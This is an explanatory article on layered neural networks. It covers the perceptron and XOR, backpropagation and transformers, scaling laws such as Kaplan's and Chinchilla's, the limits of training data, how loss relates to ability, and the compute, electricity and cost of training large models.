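# The limits of scaling layered neural networks, and the alternatives proposed

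## What a layered network is and what scaling it means

A layered neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Numbers enter at the first layer, each layer computes new numbers from the output of earlier ones, and the last layer produces a result, such as a label for a picture or a probability for every word that might come next in a sentence. Most AI systems in use, including the language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are layered neural networks. Their design descends from the perceptron, a model of the brain from the 1950s. They have improved since then largely because developers made them bigger and trained them on more data with more computation, which people in the field call scaling.

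### The perceptron and exclusive-or

Frank Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958) describes a hypothetical nervous system with three kinds of parts. A retina of sensory points, each on or off, registers a picture. Association units receive excitatory and inhibitory signals from points scattered over the retina, and each unit fires if the sum of its signals reaches a threshold. Response units receive signals from the association units and produce the output. Learning changes the strength of each association unit's signals. In the simplest version, a unit's signals grow stronger whenever it is active, so a picture that has once produced a response tends to produce the same one again.

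Later textbooks keep only the core of this, a weighted sum followed by a threshold. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, the unit's output is 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b ≥ 0

and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each input counts, and the bias b shifts the point at which the unit fires.

Such a unit can compute "and" or "or", but not exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. If it could, the input (0, 0) would have to give 0, so b would be negative. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have to give 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b would both be at least zero. Their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, would then be at least zero too, so w₁ + w₂ + b would be at least −b, which is positive. But (1, 1) must give 0, which requires w₁ + w₂ + b to be negative, so no choice of weights works for all four inputs. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and a single unit can only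 divide the square with a straight line. The two corners that need a 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a broader limit in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They showed that a perceptron cannot compute whether the number of active inputs is odd or even if each of its association units receives signals from only part of the input. This problem is called parity, and XOR is its smallest case. The proof applies only to perceptrons with this restriction, though people often retell it as a proof that neural networks in general cannot compute XOR. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) credits the same book with pointing to longer chains of intermediate units as a remedy.

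### Adding a layer

The remedy for XOR takes two extra units. The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, works through this case in its chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*. It replaces the threshold with the function max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A unit that uses this function is called a rectified linear unit.

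h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2·h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2·h₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit h₁ counts the active inputs. The unit h₂ stays at zero until both inputs are active, and then it cancels the count. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which no straight line could separate from the other two, now share the point h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. A weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ is then enough to produce the correct output.

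The bend in max(0, z) is essential. Without it, the output becomes x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x₁ − x₂. This is a single weighted sum again, and it gives the wrong answer, 2, for (0, 0). Grosse's *Multilayer Perceptrons* shows that any number of purely linear layers stacked together equals a single linear layer.

This toy network illustrates the basic terms. A layer is a group of units that compute side by side from the output of earlier layers. The layer holding h₁ and h₂ is called a hidden layer because the training examples give the right final answer but not what these units should compute. Width is the number of units in a layer, here two. Depth is the number of layers, though Grosse notes that people might call a network with one hidden layer a one-layer, two-layer or three-layer network, depending on whether they count the input and the output. A parameter is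 one adjustable number. The XOR network has nine: four weights from the inputs to the hidden units, a bias for each hidden unit, two weights from the hidden units to the output, and an output bias, which is zero here.

A network with one hidden layer can reproduce any table of answers to D yes-or-no inputs if the layer is wide enough. Grosse shows this by building a network with one hidden unit for each possible combination of inputs, which activates only for that combination. This takes 2ᴰ units, over a million for twenty inputs, and the network only memorises the table. That a big enough network can represent almost anything is therefore a weak reason to expect much of big networks. It matters more whether a network of practical size can learn a solution from examples, and whether that solution also works for inputs outside them.

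### How training sets the parameters

A person chose the nine numbers in the XOR example, but nobody can choose billions by hand, so a procedure has to find them. It starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For XOR, a natural choice is the squared error averaged over the four inputs. The best linear model outputs 0.5 for every input, which gives a loss of 0.25, while the network in the table has a loss of zero.

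Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each parameter, it computes the derivative, which is how fast the loss would rise if the parameter rose a little, and then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. If the weight on h₂ in the XOR network is −1 instead of −2, the output for (1, 1) is 1 instead of 0, and the loss is 0.25. The derivative for that weight is 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the weight moves from −1 to −1.25. If the other parameters stay fixed, the output drops to 0.75 and the loss falls to about 0.14. More steps bring the weight closer to −2. In real training, all the parameters move at once.

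Parameters in the hidden layer affect the loss only through the layers that follow. Backpropagation calculates their derivatives by starting from the derivative at the output and working back towards the input, multiplying by the weights along the way. In the spoiled network, the derivative at the faulty output is 0.5 and the path back to h₂ runs through a weight of −1, so the derivative for the bias of h₂ is −0.5 and gradient descent will raise that bias. The calculation for each layer reuses the results from the layer after it, so one backward sweep gives the derivatives for every parameter.

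Rosenblatt's threshold does not work with gradient descent. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a small change in a weight usually changes nothing, and the gradient gives no direction for adjusting it. Grosse gives this as the reason for replacing hard thresholds with smoother functions. The online textbook chapter *Breaking Through* notes that multi-layer networks could solve XOR, but that in 1969 the field had no broadly effective way to train them. Backpropagation changed that when it came into general use after 1986. It does not guarantee finding the best weights, however, because the loss of a network with hidden layers is not a single smooth bowl. *Deep Feedforward Networks* warns that where gradient descent ends up depends on its random starting values.

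### The transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, but a twelve-word German title by Einstein comes to 27 tokens (Jurafsky and Martin 2026, *Introduction*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers that have the same structure but different parameters. A stack might have 12 to 96 layers, or more (Jurafsky and Martin 2025, *Transformers*). Each layer has two main steps.

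The attention step moves information between tokens. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken; change "tired" to "wide" and it means the road. The vector for "it" therefore has to draw on the vectors for other words. The step works as follows for the token at position i:

1. Three learned tables of weights turn every token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v.
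2. The score of an earlier token j is the product qᵢ·kⱼ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), divided by the square root of their length. Token i also gets a score for itself.
3. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. The output is the sum of the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight.

A layer runs several such computations in parallel, known as heads, and combines their results.

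The perceptron step then processes each token separately, computing max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. Like the XOR network, it has a hidden layer of rectified units followed by a weighted sum, and differs only in size. In the original transformer, it takes in 512 numbers, passes them through a hidden layer of 2,048 units, and outputs 512 numbers. With the dimensions that Jurafsky and Martin give for that model, an attention step has about one million weights and a perceptron step about two million, so roughly two thirds of a layer's weights are in the perceptron step, the older of the two designs.

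After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In an example from *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, so it would be about 0.8 for "all" and 2.5 for "that". Pretraining, the first and general stage of training, repeats this over an enormous body of text, using backpropagation and gradient descent to adjust the parameters. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions.

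Transformers keep much of the perceptron's layout. Their units still compute weighted sums and are arranged in layers, and within one pass the signal still runs one way, from the input up. (Rosenblatt's 1958 design also had feedback between the response units and the last set of association units.) The main difference is attention. A perceptron's weights are fixed once training ends, while an attention step computes new weights from the text it is processing, so the same parameters can link "it" to the chicken in one sentence and to the road in another. Transformers also have connections that skip layers. Each step adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it, as a plain stack would, so an early layer's output can reach a much later layer directly. The learning rule is also new. Grosse calls "multilayer perceptron" an unfortunate name because most such networks have very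 little to do with the original perceptron algorithm.

Information flows one way through the layers, but the procedure for generating text runs the network in a loop. The model produces one token, appends it to the text, and runs the whole stack again on the longer text. A model that writes out a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning before its answer, uses this loop.

### Four things called scaling

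As early as 1960, Rosenblatt wrote, in a passage quoted by Thompson and colleagues, that as connections multiply "the burden on a conventional digital computer soon becomes excessive." The unit for that burden is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Each use of a weight takes about two FLOPs, one multiplication and one addition. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, therefore needs roughly 800 billion FLOPs to process one token, not counting the comparisons between tokens in attention.

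People use the word "scaling" for four changes. The first is to add parameters, by making the layers wider or stacking more of them. The second is to train on more data; Llama 3.1 405B was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. The third is to use more training computation. This usually follows from the first two, since training computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, but a developer can also increase it alone by training on the same data again. Jurafsky and Martin name these three as the main determinants of a language model's performance, and scaling laws are formulas fitted to the relation between them and performance. The fourth is to use more computation during inference, which is the use of a model after training, while leaving its parameters unchanged. A developer can do this by letting the model write a longer chain of thought, or by having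 it produce many answers and picking one.

One of these changes can substitute for another. A small model trained for longer on more text can match a larger one and costs less to use, which is why, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, developers often prefer it. A company also pays for training once per model, but for inference with every question. So a claim that scaling works, or has stopped working, is hard to assess without knowing which of the four changes it refers to. Evidence that longer reasoning helps, for instance, does not show that adding another hundred billion parameters would.

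Nobody seriously disputes that scaling has worked so far, but researchers disagree about what comes next. According to *AI's Scale* (MacKenzie, 2026), supporters of neural networks spent years suspecting that they lacked the right algorithms, when the problem was mainly that their networks were too small. Since the early 2010s, the computation behind leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He considers this good news because the gains are predictable. But a logarithm also means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the resources by the same factor, and MacKenzie emphasizes the money and electricity this takes. Thompson and colleagues warned in 2020 that this kind of progress was fast becoming unsustainable. Spending has kept rising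 since, so the warning was at least early, though investors' willingness to pay doesn't reduce the resources each gain requires. Other researchers want to change the design itself. *Dimensionality and dynamics for next-generation artificial neural networks* (Wang and Fan, 2025), for example, proposes links between units in the same layer, as well as feedback loops.

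## How error falls as networks, data and compute grow

A scaling law lets a developer estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before paying to train it. The developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve to their losses, and extends the curve to the larger size. The loss is the average next-token loss on text the model did not see in training, also called the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.3 means a perplexity of about 10. A model would have a perplexity of 10 if it always split its probability equally among ten tokens that included the right one.

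### Parameters or data

Jared Kaplan and colleagues set out the first widely used scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. As long as data and computation were plentiful, the loss followed a power law, falling in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Each doubling of N therefore cut the loss by about 5%. The exponent for data was 0.095, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by about 6%. The balance between width and depth made little difference.

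They also worked out how to divide a growing amount of computation, C, between model size and training text. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens, D, as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the computation should build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, which followed a few months later, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

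Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded instead, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computation, both should be about 3.2 times as large. In practice this came to roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division of computation in three ways. The first held model size fixed and varied the number of tokens. The second held computation fixed and varied model size to find the size with the lowest loss. The third fitted one formula to all the losses together.

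DeepMind tested the conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on more than four times as much text. It outperformed Gopher and GPT-3 across a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from school and professional subjects, it scored 67.5%, over seven points above Gopher. It also took less computation to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

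Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement to the schedule for the step size. Training usually shrinks the steps of gradient descent on a planned schedule, and the small steps near the end lower the loss considerably. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, so the loss partway through a run was higher than it would have been if the schedule had been set to end there.

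Later work found another cause of the gap in how the two teams counted parameters. The 2020 paper left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector. This table makes up much of a small model. Six layers of the size used in the original transformer hold about 19 million parameters, while a table of 50,000 tokens with 512 numbers each holds about 26 million. As such a model grows, the parameter count in its layers rises proportionally faster than the total, so counting only the layers exaggerates how quickly the best size rises with computation. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced the gap between the two results in their own experiments by including or leaving out the embeddings.

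### The Chinchilla formula

The formula from the 2022 paper is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because most sentences can continue in more than one sensible way. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite model, and B/D^β is the loss added by having finite data. The constants A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

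Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs, because each parameter uses two FLOPs per token in the forward pass and about four more in the backward pass. The table applies this formula to Gopher, Chinchilla, and a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOPs | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
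| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Tenfold Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Limited size adds slightly more to Chinchilla's loss than to Gopher's, but limited data adds much less. A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data needs a hundred times the computation, and its loss is only about 6% lower. But most of the loss is a floor that scaling cannot remove. The part that scaling can reduce halves, from 0.247 to 0.124, and halving it again would take roughly another hundredfold increase in computation.

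The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. Minimizing L while holding N × D fixed makes N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), or C^0.45 and C^0.55 with the published values. The penalty that shrinks faster needs less of the extra compute. This partly explains a puzzle that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises about the 2020 results, in which loss fell faster with data than with parameters, yet the advice was to use extra compute mostly to add parameters. The 2020 exponents, 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, would give C^0.56 for parameters, well short of the recommended C^0.73.

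The exponent for parameters is 0.076 in the 2020 formula and 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula. The main difference between the formulas is that the 2020 one has no floor, and Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving out the floor can shrink a fitted exponent by more than half. Both formulas describe small models well and nearly agree over the range of sizes in the 2020 experiments, but they give very different forecasts for large models. With unlimited data, both predict that doubling the parameters of a 300-million-parameter model will cut its total loss by 5%. At 300 billion parameters, the 2020 formula still predicts a 5% cut, while the Chinchilla formula predicts only 0.6%.

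The Chinchilla constants needed correction. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), recovered the data points from the published figures and fitted the formula again. They got a floor of about 1.82 and exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, and they found the original margins of error far too narrow for the number of models trained. The original constants implied that 1% more data would have helped Chinchilla about 1.6 times as much as 1% more parameters, and so that DeepMind should have trained a smaller model for longer. With the corrected constants, the two gains are almost equal, as they should be when compute is divided optimally between parameters and data, and the formula's result matches those of the other two methods.

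The correction also shows how uncertain the floor is. The loss of 1.81 predicted for the tenfold model is just below the corrected floor of 1.82, so by the new fit no model could reach it on that kind of text. The two fits to the same training runs agree closely within the range of the data but give different floors. Barkeshli and colleagues recommend dropping the formula. They argue that it has little theoretical support and often fits worse than separate curves for parameters and data, or than a small neural network trained to predict the losses. Later work cited by Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text.

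### Where the power law comes from

A common explanation is that the power law comes from the data. In ordinary text, a few words are very common and most are rare, and their frequencies roughly follow a power law known as Zipf's law. The skills needed to predict text might be distributed in the same way. Suppose there are many separate skills, and the k-th most common one is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A network with room for n skills learns the n most common ones. The skills it lacks add a loss proportional to the sum of 1/k^(1+a) over all k above n, which is about 1/(a·n^a). If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, this loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, with exponent a.

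Theorists have shown that power laws in the data produce power laws in the loss for simpler methods, such as linear regression. Language models differ greatly from linear regression, however, and Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data needs to contain a power law at all. They built a network of 8,192 points joined by 53,292 randomly placed links, so that each point had about 13 neighbours. A random walk repeatedly moves from the current point to one of its neighbours, each equally likely. The sequence of points serves as the text, and a two-layer transformer learns to predict the next point. The number of links per point clusters around the average, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially, so the data contains no power law for the model to learn.

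The loss still followed a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power-law curves fitted better than exponential ones, with errors about 7 times smaller for parameters and 24 times smaller for data. Sampling error partly explains this. The task amounts to learning a table of probabilities, and estimating them by counting how often each step occurs would give an excess loss that shrinks as 1/D, where D is the number of observations. This is a power law with exponent 1. The transformers improved more slowly with data, and no simple argument yet explains their exponent of 0.75.

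So power laws in the data aren't necessary, at least in this setting, but the data still affects how steep the curve is. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained models on progressively simpler imitations of English, ending with text in which each token depends only on the one before it. The exponent for parameters changed steadily as the language became simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. They also reproduced the main scaling results for real language with two-layer transformers that read only 100 tokens at a time. Since such shallow models can produce a smooth curve, the curve isn't evidence that a network has learned to reason or do anything else that needs many layers.

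### Whether a new design changes the exponent

When the compute budget is divided optimally between network size and data, the loss depends only on compute: L(C) = E + K·C^−γ. In the Chinchilla formula, γ equals αβ/(α+β), or about 0.15. A better design or training method can lower K, raise γ, or both, and the difference between these two effects becomes large as compute keeps growing.

Lowering K saves the same fraction of computation at every scale. Muon, a recent replacement for the standard version of gradient descent, makes training about 40% more efficient, which at γ = 0.15 corresponds to a reducible loss about 5% lower. This is worth a lot of money, but raising the exponent saves a larger fraction as computation grows. If a new design starts at the same reducible loss as the old one and has an exponent 10% higher, then after a millionfold increase in computation the old design needs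 four times as much computation to match its loss.

Most known improvements affect only K, and many researchers take this to be the rule. The best-known exception is the transformer. Kaplan and colleagues compared it with the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, the previous leading design for language. An LSTM reads one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. The two designs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about equally well. After roughly a hundred tokens the LSTM stopped improving, while the transformer, which can attend to any earlier token, kept improving. Larger transformers made better use of the extra text, which gave the design a better exponent for parameters.

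In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) cite this comparison as evidence against the view that design affects only the constant, and they report smaller exponent gains of their own from networks that become deeper during training. They also warn that some techniques help small models but help less as models grow, and that a badly tuned baseline can make a rival's exponent look better than it is. To avoid this, they tuned a separate training recipe for every design. A convincing case for any alternative to the plain transformer needs the same separate tuning and an advantage that holds or widens over several model sizes. A good result at a single size could come from a better constant, a better exponent or tuning.

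### The supply of text

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text is around 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 15-trillion-parameter model, using about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. The larger run would use at least 270 times as much compute, a level that growth of four- to fivefold a year would reach in about four years. Developers who train small models for longer, to make them cheaper to use, reach the data limit sooner. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter.

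The obvious response is to train on the same text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much this helps in 2023. In their fit, U unique tokens repeated R more times are worth

U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens, where R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes through the data are worth about 3.7 passes' worth of new text, so modest repetition costs little. But the value levels off at around 16 times the original data, however often the model reads it. Beyond that, more passes mostly lead to overfitting: the model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else.

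In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues studied how low the loss can go when data is fixed and computation is unlimited. Working with 200 million tokens, they found that adding passes over the data and parameters in the usual way eventually makes the loss rise. Larger models kept improving when the team used stronger weight decay, which discourages memorizing by pulling every weight towards zero at each step. The best setting was 30 times the usual one. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Together these methods matched the standard recipe with about a fifth of the data. The team then trained a single model, eight times smaller than the group, to imitate it, and this model kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

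This is good evidence that standard training uses text wastefully, because until recently text was plentiful and computation was the bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, since Llama's training set is 75,000 times as big as the one in these experiments. Chen and colleagues also note that larger models need more weight decay, so developers must retune it at every scale. Their own tests, with ten passes over 100 million tokens, suggest that running the same layers several times also reduces overfitting.

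Another response is synthetic data, meaning text that models write. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that if each generation of models trains only on the output of the one before, rare content disappears and the text degenerates. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that this doesn't happen if developers keep the human text and add the synthetic text to it. The harder limit is that a model's output can rearrange and explain what the model learned from its data, but can't add facts about the world unless something outside the model checks or supplies them. Mathematics and programming have proof checkers and software tests to do this, but history and medicine mostly have no equivalent.

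Synthetic data can still make training much cheaper. Chen and colleagues describe HRM-Text, a one-billion-parameter model whose developers spent about $1,500 training it on 40 billion real and synthetic tokens. Its scores on reasoning tests are competitive with those of open models two to seven times its size. But it was trained on pairs of instructions and answers instead of the raw text used in ordinary pretraining, and its layers run repeatedly, so the result doesn't show how much the synthetic data contributed.

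### From loss to ability

People use language models for tasks such as writing programs and finding proofs, and a model's loss is only a rough guide to how well it does them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and proposed them as a basis for limits that AI companies would agree on. The models predicted unseen code from OpenAI's codebase, so their losses aren't comparable with Chinchilla's. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

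As the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical probability given to the correct next token rises from 37% to 47%. That rise looks small next to the difference between GPT-3.5 and a model that does original mathematics, partly because the loss is an average over mostly easy tokens. Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on understanding what a program does, and that a better model raises the probability of getting that token right from 1% to 50%. The average loss then falls by only 0.04, half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Long tasks also magnify small differences. If one mistake ruins a hundred-step proof, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of its proofs, and one that is right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%.

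The share of reducible loss removed also depends on the unknown floor. For OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about half of the reducible loss if the floor were 0.6, but only a sixth if it were close to zero. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of the measure.

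OpenAI's loss has recently been falling much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight lines to the figures and find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and 0.156 a year since. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but would like to see the same chart plotted against computation. That comparison matters for scaling because a scaling law relates loss to parameters, data and computation. The current chart shows loss over time, which can fall because of better training methods as well as bigger budgets. Zvi Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which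 alters the loss per token, and its test set is small. He still thinks the acceleration is probably real.

Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss isn't enough to predict which abilities the model will have. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases of what they called emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until the model reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%, so steady progress on digits looks like a sudden leap in arithmetic. Over 92% of the emergent abilities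 that Schaeffer and colleagues examined on a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

Their argument explains many of the jumps, though perhaps not all. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. On some tests, performance was no better than chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even with scoring that gave partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring also often measures what people care about, since a program with one wrong line may not run. An ability can therefore build up gradually inside a model and still become useful suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

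Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, raised a different objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and a useful forecast of a model's strength after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect the effect of the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a pretraining loss of about 0.90. Faisal reports that they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model, has a lower loss than all three, about 0.876, but scores only 137.

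Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. Pachocki's case for loss as a measure still partly holds. He describes the other techniques as ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from pretraining, and the mathematical results did arrive along with a lower loss. But he accepts that loss leaves out advances made after pretraining, and these accounted for most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older and far less capable.

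## What the growth costs in computation, electricity and money

### From parameters to gigawatt-hours

The electricity needed to train a language model follows from the size of the network and the amount of text it reads. Take a model with 2 trillion parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter, or 41 trillion tokens in all. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, training takes about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Suppose that each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOPs per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, switches and cooling. Then:

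5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or 347 million chip-hours

347 million chip-hours × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 490 gigawatt-hours

A developer who wants to finish in 100 days needs about 145,000 chips, which together draw about 200 megawatts the whole time.

The speed and the power are assumptions. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second in the number format common in training, so the example assumes 40% of the maximum. Much of the remaining capacity goes unused while chips wait for data from memory or from other chips. At 30%, the run would take a third more chip-hours and up to a third more electricity. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt-hour, so the same run would use less electricity on them.

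The research institute Epoch AI made a similar estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours, and cost $490 million. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplied this by 2.03 to include other computing hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then took three quarters of the result because chips in training draw less than their maximum on average. This gives about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, close to the 1.4 in the example. The agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right, since both calculations use the same method and Epoch AI inferred the chip-hours from xAI's vague public statements. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, which gives a range of about 86 million to 396 million chip-hours.

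Electricity is a small part of the cost. At Epoch AI's range of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, Grok 4's electricity cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5% to 13% of the total. Most of the rest went to chips. The final run is also a small part of developing a model. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that final runs took less than a quarter of the research computing budget at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments, dead ends and unreleased models took most of the remainder.

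### How fast the bill is growing

Epoch AI tracks most of the quantities in this calculation in *Trends in AI*, *AI energy use* and *AI data centers*.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation to train leading language models | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |
| Power needed to train them | 2× |
| Energy efficiency of AI hardware | 1.4× |
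| Computing capacity of the largest data center | 3.3× |
| Power capacity of the largest data center | 2.3× |

The last two rows convert doubling times of seven and ten months into yearly rates.

The money figures are consistent: if a training budget grows 3.5-fold and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation, the run grows 5.2-fold, close to the fivefold trend. The data center figures are also consistent, because computing capacity has grown 1.4 times as fast as power, which matches the yearly gain in energy efficiency. Training power is harder to reconcile with training computation, because twice the power on chips 1.4 times as efficient gives only 2.8 times the computation. Longer runs and better use of the chips would have to supply the remaining factor of about 1.8, which is a rough estimate because the rates cover different periods. Longer runs can't keep closing this gap for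 many more years, since a 100-day run that lengthened by that factor every year would last almost eleven months after two years.

The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If a developer could use all of it as efficiently as in the example, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs would take about ten days, and a 100-day run would reach 5 × 10²⁷. Hardware for another tenfold increase therefore already exists at a single site. Ostrovsky expects that on current trends a leading training run could need 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than the largest US power plant can generate, and that companies would then link several distant data centers by optical fiber.

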